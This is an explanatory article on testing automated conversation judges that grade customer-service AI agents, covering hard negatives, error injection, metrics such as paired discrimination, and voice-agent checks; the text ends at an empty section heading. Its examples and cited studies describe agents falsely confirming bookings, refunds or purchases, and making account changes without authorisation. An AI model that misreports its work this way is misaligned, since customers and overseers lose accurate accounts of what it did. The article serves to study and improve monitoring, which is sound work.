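# Testing automated conversation judges on subtle errors

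## What a conversation judge does and what makes an error hard to see

A customer-service AI agent is a language model connected to other software. It exchanges messages with a user and sends commands to systems such as a booking database or a payment service. Each command is a tool call, and the values in it, such as a date or an amount, are its tool arguments. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making tests for such agents harder and broader, describes how a run proceeds. At each turn the agent either sends a message, which hands the turn to the user, or makes a tool call, which may change the database or return information, and then continues. Only the agent sees the tool's result, so the user has to rely on what the agent says. The full record of a run, with every message, tool call and tool result, is its trajectory.

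A conversation judge is a second language model that reads such a conversation, with or without the tool record, and decides whether the agent failed. The judge has plenty of evidence when the agent refuses a reasonable request or answers a different question. A mistake is harder to detect when the conversation reads well from beginning to end.

### A table on the wrong evening

OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents uses the example of a caller to a fictional restaurant who corrects a date, and lists booking the old date as a failure to test for. In a slightly longer version of that call, Maya asks for a table for two at 7 p.m. on 7 August. The agent checks and tells her the table is free. Maya apologises and says she meant the 6th. The agent says that's no trouble and calls the booking tool with her name, the time, the party size and the date 2026-08-07. The tool returns a reservation number.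 The agent warmly tells Maya she is all set for the 6th, but when she arrives that day, there is no table for her.

A judge that receives only the final reply, a polite and specific confirmation, has nothing to compare it with. It will pass the call, as would any person given only that reply.

If anything, the call looks better with the transcript. The judge can now see Maya's correction and the agent's acceptance of it, and the date in the last message matches the one she settled on. Someone checking whether the agent had listened would count this in its favour.

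The mistake appears only in the tool record, where it is a single character, the 7 at the end of 2026-08-07. To find it, the judge has to compare the tool argument with Maya's correction and with the confirmation. The tool's response doesn't reveal the error, because the booking for the 7th succeeded. The date also looks plausible, because Maya had asked for 7 August a minute earlier. A judge that only checks whether the argument appears somewhere in the conversation will therefore miss the error.

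If a judge passes this call after receiving only the transcript, it lacked the evidence of the error, and no judge could have done better than guess. If it also received the tool record, it had the evidence and failed to use it. Readers of a test result therefore need to know what the judge received before they blame it for missing the error.

### What goes in and what comes out

Researchers vary these inputs on purpose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is a study of agents that claim a task is done when the system's records show it is not. Advani gave judges the full trajectory, the trajectory without its closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool outputs. Cutting the agent's words removes the warm confirmation, but on Maya's call that would help only if the remaining material still included the date.

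Judges on live traffic also need facts about the business. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe judges for agents that answer on behalf of many merchants. A promise to ship in three days can be true for one merchant and false for another, so the judge needs the catalogue, policies and procedures of the merchant in question. All of their judges draw on one shared store of these facts, which prevents two judges from scoring the same conversation against different information.

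The output also takes several forms. Each of Luo and Gao's judges answers one narrow question with a yes or no and a written reason, and a separate set of rules combines the answers into a verdict on the conversation. Advani's judges returned a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, plus a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converted these into a suspicion score, which was the confidence when the verdict was "not completed" and one minus the confidence when it was "completed". A judge 95% confident that Maya's booking went through would give her call a suspicion score of 0.05. A judge can also compare two conversations and choose the better one, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists as a standard option. This is useful for choosing between two versions of an agent, but it doesn't show whether either conversation was correct.

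Teams use automated judges because people cannot read every conversation. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts regularly and calls it a critical skill, but concedes that it takes a lot of time, doesn't scale and suffers from reviewer fatigue. Complaints are a poor substitute because few users send any, and Maya could not have complained before the 6th anyway.

Human reviewers also miss failures. Luo and Gao describe one product whose reviewers recognised only 58% of failed conversations before an investigation raised the figure to 80%.

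Most teams mix methods. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of teams relied on human checks and 52% on language-model judges, often both. The teams interviewed in depth that used judges all paired them with people. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and people also reviewed a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This is a sensible way to use expert time, but it can miss a problem in a call like Maya's. If the judge passes the call with high confidence, a person will review it only if it is in the random sample.

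### Where the term "hard negative" comes from

A hard negative is a conversation that contains a real failure but reads like a good one, so the judge is likely to miss it. The term is much older than conversation judges. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the idea to the mid-1990s, when Sung and Poggio were training a program to find faces in pictures. Nearly every patch of a picture is background, and most background patches are too easy for the program to learn from. Sung and Poggio therefore ran the partly trained program, collected the background patches it had mistaken for faces, added them to the training set and trained it again. Later researchers called this hard negative mining. A "negative" was a patch without a face, and it was "hard" if the program mistook it for one.

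Researchers working on search took up the idea. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained a system to find passages that answer a question. Their hard negatives were passages that shared many of the question's words but did not contain the answer. In one comparison, adding one such passage per question to the training data raised the share of questions with an answer among the top five results from 52.1% to 65.0%. The term keeps this meaning in *ReasonRank* (2025), which asks a language model to pick out passages that have superficial word overlap with the query but do not help with it.

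Dialogue researchers reached the same conclusion by testing their automatic scorers. ADEM, a neural network that rated replies from 1 to 5, had agreed well with human ratings when its developers introduced it. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested it on damaged replies. Good human replies averaged 2.75 both in their original form and with their words in reverse order. Replies that simply repeated the conversation scored 3.03.

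Researchers moved on from scrambled text, a crude attack, to wrong replies that sounded plausible. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the DailyDialog++ dataset, for which annotators wrote irrelevant replies using words from the conversation. One wrong reply to a boast about doing push-ups suggests pushing up the window. The team's own scorer, trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, told good replies from randomly chosen wrong ones with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 67% on the handwritten wrong replies, where guessing would give 50%. Training on both kinds of wrong reply raised the second figure to 93%, so the weakness was at least partly due to the scorer's training data.

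Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, automated the writing of wrong replies. One of their methods blanks out parts of a good reply and has a language model fill the gaps as if the reply belonged to a different conversation. They required the result to stay close to the topic and contain a definite error, but one that models at the time would probably accept as correct. These requirements are close to the modern definition of a subtle error, and the paper's list of errors already included wrong time expressions.

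Language-model judges are much less likely than older trained scorers to prefer a reply that merely repeats the earlier conversation. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) tested such replies on everyday conversations. UniEval, an older trained scorer, rated them above the genuine reply 76% of the time, while a prompted GPT-4 did so 6% of the time. In the same study, agreement with human ratings was a poor guide to robustness. Judges built on GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings on those conversations, but putting a speaker label such as "teacher:" in front of a reply raised its score above the original's in 11% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 32% with Mixtral.

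Using only the dialogue, a careful reader could reject every wrong reply in these early tests. But the agent's confirmation to Maya fits the conversation at that point, and it is false because of something that happened elsewhere. Such errors include a wrong date or a refund of the wrong amount.

A hard negative is negative because the agent failed, whatever the judge answers. The term causes some confusion because writers also use "negative" for the judge's answer. "Positive" is also inconsistent, and in Luo and Gao's work it means a defect for some measures and a completed task for others. Plain words are safer for the judge's own mistakes. A miss is a faulty conversation that the judge passes, and a false alarm is a correct conversation that it flags.

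### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a team gives a judge 200 conversations, half of them faulty, and gets these (invented) results.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversation | 60 (catch) | 40 (miss) | 100 |
| Correct conversation | 10 (false alarm) | 90 (correct pass) | 100 |

Recall is the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct conversations that it flags, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are faulty, here 60 out of 70, or about 86%. Precision depends on how common faults are, so it would be lower on traffic where fewer than half of the conversations are faulty.

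Recall has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a judge that flags everything has a recall of 100% and is useless. Luo and Gao subtract the false-alarm rate from recall, which gives 0.50 for the judge in the table and zero for a judge whose flags carry no information. When they first audited a panel of judges that had been in production for over a year, the difference for failures of the agent's own ability was −0.022, even though the measures for the individual components had all looked acceptable.

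A single recall figure can also hide how the judge performs on the cases that matter most here. Suppose 50 of the 100 faulty conversations were obvious failures and 50 were hard negatives, and the judge caught 48 of the obvious failures and 12 of the hard negatives. Its overall recall would be 60%, even though it caught 96% of the first group and 24% of the second. Adding more obvious failures to the test could raise overall recall to about 80% without any change to the judge.

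All these figures assume that the judge answers yes or no. If it gives a score instead, someone has to choose a threshold for flagging a conversation. A threshold that flags more conversations leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a random faulty conversation as more suspect than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the judge scores every faulty conversation as more suspect than every correct one.

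### A program that never reads the conversation

Maya's booking would fail a state check, which is a program that compares the final database with the state it should be in, regardless of what anyone said. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to grade agents on simulated customer-service tasks, each with an annotated goal state. For Maya, the goal would be one reservation for two at 7 p.m. on 6 August. The database holds one for 7 August, so the run fails, however warm the confirmation was.

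However, someone has to write down the goal state. In a test suite, whoever writes the task can do that in advance. On live calls, the right final state depends on what the caller asked for, and the only record of that is the conversation. Working out that "sorry, the 6th" replaces the earlier date is a language task, so the team still needs a model or a person to read the call.

A state check also has blind spots. If the agent in Maya's call had booked the 6th correctly but told her the 7th, the database would be correct and she would arrive a day late. τ-bench can catch some of these errors because, according to *Counsel* (2026), its grading checks both the database and whether the agent communicated required confirmations, such as a price. However, *A Matter of TASTE* reports that in practice most tasks leave such communication checks out of the main score. A state check can also fail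 a good run. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the task's author had planned for.

OpenAI's guide combines the two methods. Programs check the tool calls, their arguments and the final state, while a language-model judge assesses the outcome and the quality of the conversation. Where a goal state exists, the state check also supplies an answer key for testing the judge. A team can run the judge over the same conversations and pull out every run that the judge passed and the state check failed, which would include Maya's call.

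## Which subtle errors to test for, and where their evidence lies

A test set built only from wrong dates would show how well a judge catches wrong dates. Agents that handle bookings, orders and accounts make other mistakes that read just as smoothly as Maya's confirmation. A tester should cover at least these nine (the examples are invented):

- Wrong or invented tool argument. A customer corrects a delivery address from 12 to 14 Elm Road, and the agent sends the courier system number 12. Or the customer gives no phone number and the agent fills one in.
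- Wrong tool. A customer asks to pause a subscription. The agent calls the tool that cancels it and says the subscription is on hold.
- Skipped check. Company rules require the agent to ask for a date of birth before it changes an account. The agent changes the email address without asking.
- Action against a tool's result. A lookup returns a ticket marked non-refundable. The agent refunds it anyway.
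- Confirmation of something not done. A customer asks for a gift note. The agent replies that it has added the note, but it never called a tool.
- Wrong code or amount. The refund tool returns £48.50. The agent tells the customer to expect £84.50.
- Invented promise. A customer asks when a replacement will arrive. The agent guarantees Friday, though the shop guarantees no delivery dates.
- Forgotten instruction. Early in a call, a customer asks the company not to phone before noon. Ten turns later the agent arranges a callback for 9 a.m.
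- Outdated proposal. The agent offers a 9.15 train, finds that it is full and offers the 10.40 instead. The customer accepts, and the agent's summary gives the time as 9.15.

Published tests make similar distinctions. For example, *ToolFailBench* (2026) scores the choice of tool and its arguments separately from whether the answer follows what the tool returned.

### Where a judge would have to look

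Few subtle errors are visible in a single message. One exception is a total that contradicts its parts, such as £80 for two tickets at £45 each. A judge needs only that message to check the total.

The judge can detect the forgotten instruction and the outdated proposal only by comparing turns, because each message is fine by itself. For example, it has to compare the 9 a.m. callback with a request from ten turns earlier. The transcript is enough for this, provided that nobody has shortened it.

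The judge needs the tool record to catch five of the errors: the wrong argument, the wrong tool, the action that contradicts a tool's result, the false confirmation and the wrong amount. The transcript can be flawless in these cases, as it was on Maya's call.

The skipped check and the invented promise are faults only because of a policy document. The full trajectory shows that the agent changed an email address without asking for a date of birth, but a judge also needs the rule to determine that this was wrong.

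Sometimes even the tool record supports a false confirmation. Suppose a cancellation tool returns "request accepted", the agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled, and the cancellation then fails in a later step. Only the database shows that the booking is still active. On a phone call, the agent's text can be right while the customer hears something else, so the evidence is only in the audio.

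The location of the evidence for an error limits what a judge can catch. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of judges on customer-support agents, shows this limit by comparing two judges. The outcome judge receives the customer's goal and the agent's answer, and is told to report a fault only if the answer itself gives a reason to. The step judge also receives every thought, tool call and tool result.

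A judge may not use the evidence it has. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests judges on agents that operate websites, describes a GPT-4o judge that accepted an agent's own account and credited it with buying a box of cereal when no purchase had gone through.

### BabelJudge and "argument blindness"

To test whether a judge uses the tool record, the tester needs runs in which the record contains a known error. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes making these by applying one controlled edit to a correct run. The judge then has to choose the better run from the original and the edited copy. Nobody has to label the pair, because the original is better by construction, as long as the edit makes the run worse. The judge sees every pair in both orders, which reveals whether it favours whichever run comes first.

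KC defines nine edits to trajectories. Three alter arguments, by reversing a text value or shifting a number, removing a required argument, or adding a meaningless one. Two alter the tools, by swapping a tool's name for another from the same run or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist. One changes the text that a tool returned, so the rest of the run no longer matches it. The other three drop an intermediate reasoning step, cut the run off at its midpoint, or append repeated steps. Appending steps makes the worse run longer, to test whether the judge rewards length.

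KC uses "argument blindness" to mean a judge's failure to notice that one of two runs passes a wrong value to a tool. It proposes measuring how often the judge prefers the original run to an edited one in which an argument has been corrupted or a required argument removed. KC warns that a judge that does well on text may do badly here, because it may prefer the smoother-sounding run.

That warning is still a hypothesis, because *BabelJudge* contains no measured results for trajectories. KC defined the edits and measures and wrote the software, but the tool-using tasks are handmade demonstrations. All the measured results concern ordinary text answers, which KC damaged with five simpler edits, such as changing numbers or dropping names. The only judge, a compressed version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, made 800 judgements across four languages, based on ten good answers in each. It preferred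 the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the judge's verdict stayed the same for 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs.

The nine edits also need work as a source of hard negatives. Reversing the text of Maya's date turns 2026-08-06 into 60-80-6202, which a judge could reject without reading the conversation. A harder edit would change the date to the 7th, which Maya had also mentioned. KC acknowledges that the edits are conservative and leave out subtler damage. None of them targets a policy, a promise or the final confirmation. The side-by-side format also makes the task easier than judging live traffic, because the judge can look for the difference between the two runs, while live traffic has no correct run to compare with.

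### When the right value is out of view

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, measured how judges handle wrong arguments by having them score one proposed value at a time. In 257 cases, the researchers moved the correct value from the user's request to the result of an earlier tool call, which listed one right entry and seven wrong ones. The request still identified the right entry by one of its attributes. The judge received only the first 1,000 characters of the tool result. The right entry came second in one version, within those characters, and last in the other, beyond the cut. One wrong entry stayed in view in both versions.

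The AUROC of the four judges ranged from 0.92 to 0.999 when the right entry was in view. When the right entry was beyond the cut, it fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. Lack of information alone would explain a fall to chance (0.5), but the AUROC fell slightly lower because the judges tended to score the visible wrong value above the right value they couldn't see. With the full history, the three judges tested all reached at least 0.98.

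The largest of these judges had 27 billion parameters, so a frontier model might be less easily misled by a wrong value it can see. But it still couldn't recover text cut from its input, and such cuts are routine. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenAI's software kit for agents includes a trimmer that shortens tool outputs of more than 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. A tester should run the judge both on the input it will get in production, with the same cuts, and on the full record, then compare the results to measure how much the cuts weaken its performance.

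*trajectory-judge* defines a hallucinated argument roughly as a value found nowhere earlier in the run. A simple program can flag such values, but it misses Maya's wrong date. It also flags correct values, because an agent can properly use a default from the tool's description, convert a date to another format or infer a value. In a set of financial queries where Ma and colleagues had put errors into half the calls, 45% of the values with no matching text were correct.

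Testers should also check what a published score for arguments covers. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that scored tool calls. On hard queries without a reference answer, agreement with the program was between 77% and 82% for most of the agents tested. One of the program's four scores is for parameters, but it compares only argument names, so a booking with a date, a time and a party size gets full marks on that score whether the date is the 6th or the 7th.

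### A correct transcript and a wrong spoken code

Many voice agents chain three models. One transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes the reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. The log normally stores what the language model wrote. If the speech model misreads a character in a code, the caller writes down the wrong code even though the log shows the correct one.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors of this kind. In its 213 scenarios, a simulated caller speaks to an agent over live audio about flights, hospital staff administration or IT support. One agent read the confirmation code ZKLX8E aloud as ZKLXIE. Another dropped the K from flight SK915 in three consecutive turns, and a third pronounced the airport code LAX as LEX. A text judge would pass these turns, and so would a state check, since the database holds the right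 code. The caller can't tell either, because nothing in the conversation indicates the right code.

Transcribing the agent's audio again and comparing the two texts may miss mispronunciations. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-made video advertisements, reports that many speech-to-text models write the scripted word even when it is mispronounced. The team instead used a transcriber that keeps mispronunciations and had a second model compare its output with the script. Human reviewers rejected 153 of the resulting 187 flags. That result, which involved brand names, may not carry over to booking codes, but a team that uses this method should measure its false alarms first.

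Text judges can also miss errors in what the agent hears. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that recognition errors in telecom and retail calls were mainly in names, numbers, web addresses and email addresses. If the agent mishears an order number, the same wrong number appears in the transcript and the tool call, so a text judge comparing them finds no error. A state check catches the error in a test, where the caller's true order number is known in advance, but on a live call the only evidence is the recording.

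A caller's tone can also matter, since someone who says "yes, go ahead" through tears may need a different response from someone who says it cheerfully. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) keeps the caller's words fixed and changes only the audio, in situations where a written rule requires a different action for each version. All 28 voice systems tested relied too much on the words. They were agents, not judges, but a judge that reads transcripts is at a greater disadvantage because it gets identical text for both calls.

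### How EVA-Bench divides the checks

Bogavelli and colleagues check each type of evidence separately. A state check covers the database. A text judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reviews the conversation, the tool record and the agent's instructions for five faults: invented tool arguments, misreported tool results, policy violations, failure to clarify an ambiguous request, and other made-up information. An audio judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the agent's speech with the text it was supposed to speak. For agents that produce speech directly and leave no such text, the judge receives the caller's words and the tool results, and checks that the agent speaks the codes, names and amounts in them correctly.

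A run passes on accuracy only if it passes all three checks. GPT-Realtime-1.5 reached the right database state in 74% of runs but passed all three checks in 47%. A state check alone would therefore miss failures in 27% of its runs, where the database was right but the agent had failed in what it did or said along the way. Across all 12 agents, the text judge found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations. Common violations included changes made without the user's explicit authorisation.

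Three further checks cover the caller's experience. GPT-5.2 judges whether replies are short enough for speech and whether the conversation moves forward, and a program scores the timing of replies from timestamps. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which a language model also judged timing. It also reports very low agreement between audio judges and people on pronunciation, rhythm and expressiveness. An audio judge may therefore judge tone poorly even if it can verify a spoken code.

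### Choosing a judge for each check

The team chose each judge using a separate set of labelled examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and frontier models wrote others to contain particular faults. Three models rated every example. If they agreed, their rating became the reference label; otherwise, a person decided. The team scored the candidate judges on accuracy and macro-F1. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each possible rating and weights the ratings equally, so a judge gains little by always giving the most common one.

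| Check (number of examples) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (137) | **83.9% / 80.7%** | 70.8% / 68.9% | not tested | 81.0% / 78.4% |
| Speech fidelity (147) | not tested | not tested | **89.1% / 83.2%** | 91.2% / 85.9% |
| Conciseness (100) | 90.8% / 73.4% | **92.3% / 84.0%** | not tested | 91.2% / 74.4% |
| Conversation progress (136) | 74.3% / 73.1% | **78.7% / 76.7%** | not tested | 69.1% / 66.6% |

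Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, with the chosen judge in bold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better on speech, but the team chose the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 came first on two checks but was 13 points behind on faithfulness, which covers most of the errors a tester cares about here, so a team that picks one judge by its average score could easily choose the wrong one.

If all three models missed a subtle error in a hard negative, the example was labeled as fine, and a candidate that also missed the error got credit for it. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too high on the hardest cases.

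The team also compared the chosen judges with two expert linguists on 63 fresh conversations per check, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. For faithfulness, kappa was 0.84 between the judge and the linguists, and 0.74 between the two linguists. But the linguists had read the candidate judges' analyses before rating, because they found it hard to spot subtle failures in long transcripts without them. Reading the analyses first can pull people's ratings towards the judge's. In the study by Agarwaal and colleagues, one reviewer marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with a judge's findings on screen, and in 19% of the same scenes two weeks later without them.

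For speech, the linguists heard the audio and saw the intended text, but did not see the judge's output. Agreement was 0.78 between the judge and the linguists, and 0.75 among the linguists themselves. These figures are better evidence than some of the higher ones.

### Matching each error to a check

A program costs little to run and gives the same answer every time, so it should handle any error whose evidence has a fixed format. A text judge costs more, and an audio judge also needs the recording. The state checks below need a known final state, which live traffic doesn't have, so the alternative in the same cell applies there.

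| Error | Evidence needed | Cheapest adequate check |
|---|---|---|
| Total that contradicts its own parts | The message | Text judge with the message alone |
| Forgotten instruction | All turns, and the tool record if the agent acted silently | Text judge with the full transcript, plus the tool record for silent actions |
| Outdated proposal | All turns | Text judge with the full transcript |
| Wrong or invented tool argument | The request, earlier tool results, the tool's defaults and the call | State check if the call changes the database; otherwise a text judge with the uncut tool record |
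| Wrong tool | The request, the list of tools and the call | State check if the call changes the database; otherwise a text judge with the tool record and tool descriptions |
| Action against a tool's result | The result and the later call | Program, if the result is a fixed field such as "refundable: no"; otherwise a text judge with the tool record |
| Confirmation of something not done | The message and the tool record | State check if the task should change the database; otherwise a text judge with the tool record |
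| Confirmation of a change that failed after the tool accepted it | The message and the database | State check; on live traffic, a database lookup plus a text judge to identify the claim |
| Wrong code or amount in text | The message and the tool result | Program that matches codes and amounts, with a text judge for those it cannot match |
| Skipped check | The policy, the transcript and the tool record | Program, if the check is itself a tool call; otherwise a text judge with the policy |
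| Invented promise | The policy or the facts about the business | Text judge with those documents |
| Wrong code or amount in speech | The agent's audio, and the intended text or tool result | Audio judge |
| Misheard caller | The caller's audio and the tool call | State check with a scripted caller; on live calls, an audio judge |
| Tone that calls for a different action | The caller's audio and the written rule | A person who listens to the call |

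## Planting one error in a correct run

Once testers know where the evidence for an error lies, they can use error injection, which means putting an error there and checking whether a judge flags it. KC proposed such edits for trajectories but didn't measure a judge on them. Hadi Mohammadi measured one in *trajectory-judge*, with a procedure simple enough for any team that has a test copy of its own systems.

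### The procedure

Maya's restaurant booking can serve as the example.

1. Get a correct run, in which the agent books 6 August and confirms the 6th. A script can produce it, or an agent can, as long as someone checks the result.
2. Make one edit at one step. Here the tester changes the date in the booking call to the 7th, and writes down the step and the type of error.
3. Run the tool calls again on a fresh copy of the database, so that every result in the faulty run is one the tools really return.
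4. Compare the two runs. Record whether the database still ends in the right state and whether the agent's reply has changed. In this case the state is now wrong and the reply is the same.
5. Keep the original as the clean control, and have the judge read both runs separately.

Making only one edit ensures that any systematic difference between the judge's verdicts on the original and edited runs comes from that edit. If the judge flagged a run with three edits, the flag wouldn't show which of them had caused it.

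Rerunning the tools prevents accidental clues that would reveal the planted error. Suppose the booking tool repeats the date in its result. If a tester changed only the call, the record would show the agent asking for the 7th and the tool confirming the 6th. A judge could flag that mismatch without checking what Maya wanted.

The fourth step produces two easily confused labels. The first is Mohammadi's, which calls a fault silent if the case still ends in the right state and loud if it doesn't. These words describe the outcome in the shop's or restaurant's systems, so a loud fault can be very hard to notice. Maya's wrong booking is loud, although nothing in the call looks wrong. The second label records whether the reply changed, which determines whether a judge that reads only the request and the reply has any evidence of the fault.

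### An idea from software testing

Programmers have used planted errors to check their tests since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the program's test suite on every copy. If all the tests still pass on a broken copy, the suite has a gap. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that such simple errors are useful because of what they named the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones.

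A well-known problem in mutation testing is that some changes don't affect what the program does, so counting them as misses makes the tests look worse than they are. The same can happen with conversations, since changing "2 people" to "two people" in a booking isn't an error. A careful tester therefore checks that each planted error makes the run worse, and may also add harmless edits to see whether the judge flags those too.

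Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied both ideas to language-model judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its own answers in 22 ways, for example by negating a fact, altering a number or adding a mistake to a calculation. Students checked the damaged answers. The final set had 2,400 altered answers, 516 of which had only harmless changes such as paraphrases. On average, the judges failed to detect the drop in quality in more than half of cases.

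With a simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 46% of the answers with a planted factual error, but also for 29% of the answers with a harmless change. With a scoring rubric, it changed its score for only 27% of the factual errors and 4% of the harmless changes. After subtracting the reactions to harmless changes, the rubric is slightly ahead, by 23 points to 17, even though the simple prompt caught far more errors. The comparison is rough because the harmless changes also covered essays, instructions and reasoning problems. Doddapaneni and colleagues worked with single answers and left tool use to later research.

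### The refund desk

Mohammadi's agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Its seven tools find a customer, look up an order, fetch the refund policy for an item, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, escalate if the customer isn't eligible, and claim only what the records support. The cases cover six scenarios. In one, the customer is due a full refund, and in another, a refund minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent must escalate because the return window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded the order.

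The refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. Mohammadi designed it this way deliberately, arguing that a real payment system would do the same. If the tool blocked unchecked refunds, skipping the check would always make the outcome wrong, and there would be no way to test a skipped check that leaves the outcome correct.

A fixed six-step script handles every case correctly, and an automated test confirms this for each run. A second program then plants the faults, 50 of each type.

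| Fault | The edit | Final outcome | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again where it should fetch the policy | Right | Unchanged |
| Invented argument | Fetches the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Right | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Omits the eligibility check and refunds the order total | Right at full price, wrong if a fee applies | Unchanged |
| Ignored result | Checks eligibility, then refunds the total despite the fee | Wrong | Unchanged |
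| Early stop | Ends before any refund or escalation | Wrong | Now a promise to get back to the customer |
| Invented promise | Adds one false sentence to the reply | Right | One sentence longer |

With 100 clean runs, this made 400 trajectories. Of the 300 faults, 175 were silent and 125 loud, and 200 left the reply unchanged.

Five judges assessed every trajectory. One was a program with eight rules about amounts, identities, arguments and the order of steps. An outcome judge read only the request and the reply, while a step judge read everything and had to check each step. Both used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. Another step judge used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth judge took a majority vote over three answers from the 14B step judge, which tripled the compute for no measurable gain.

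### Paired discrimination

The outcome judge detected none of the four faults, yet it flagged 76% of the refunds that ignored a fee, 74% of those made without the eligibility check, and 34% each of the runs with the wrong tool and the invented argument. A team given these figures as recall would probably conclude that the judge was decent at spotting bad refunds and poor at spotting the other two faults.

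The clean controls show why. Paired discrimination compares the judge's verdict on each faulty run with its verdict on the same run before the edit:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the clean one) ÷ all pairs

Pairs in which the judge flags both runs or neither cancel out, so the result equals the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean controls. The score is 1 if a judge flags every faulty run and no control, and 0 if its flags are unrelated to the fault. Luo and Gao's measure, recall minus the false-alarm rate, has the same form. The advantage of pairing is that each control differs from its faulty run only in the error, so a judge's score can't rise or fall because the faults happen to occur in unusual cases.

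The outcome judge's expected paired discrimination on these four faults must be zero, because they change neither the request nor the reply. The judge therefore receives the same input for the clean run and the faulty run. If it flags that input with probability *p*, it flags each run with probability *p*, and its expected paired discrimination is *p* − *p* = 0. Its expected recall, however, is *p*, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

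This argument holds for any model and any prompt, so a frontier model restricted to the same input would also score zero. The proof applies unless the judge has another source of evidence, such as access to the order database. In *trajectory-judge*, the set included the clean control for 151 of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. The outcome judge, running without deliberate randomness, gave both members of all 151 pairs the same verdict, confidence and written reason.

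Recall was 76% for some faults and 34% for others because the judge flagged correct replies much more often in some scenarios. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund, 10 of 17 with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 where the shop had already refunded the order, but none of the 50 in the other three scenarios. The skipped check and the ignored result, which had the 76% recall, can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most replies there anyway. The other two faults can occur in any scenario, and their recall of 34% is close to the 33% of all clean runs that the judge flagged.

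In October, Mohammadi reran the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. A team tracking only recall would have looked for the cause of a decline in detection, even though the judge hadn't been detecting the faults before the rerun either.

Here are the main results for all five judges. The last column covers the 251 faults whose clean control was in the set.

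| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Outcome judge, 14B | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Step judge, 14B | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Step judge, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Majority of three, 14B | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |

The 8B judge has the best recall in the table, but its verdicts are useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, including every clean run. It did name the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged, so its output contained some information about the error. Its written reasons were repetitive, with only 15 different texts in 400 verdicts.

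Splitting recall into silent and loud faults doesn't solve the problem. The outcome judge flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones, but after pairing, the figures are 0.39 and 0.05. Both paired figures come entirely from the early stops and the invented promises, the only faults that alter the reply. Each group contains just one of those fault types, so the experiment can't show whether the difference is due to the outcome or to a holding message being easier to spot than a false promise.

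### What the step judge caught and missed

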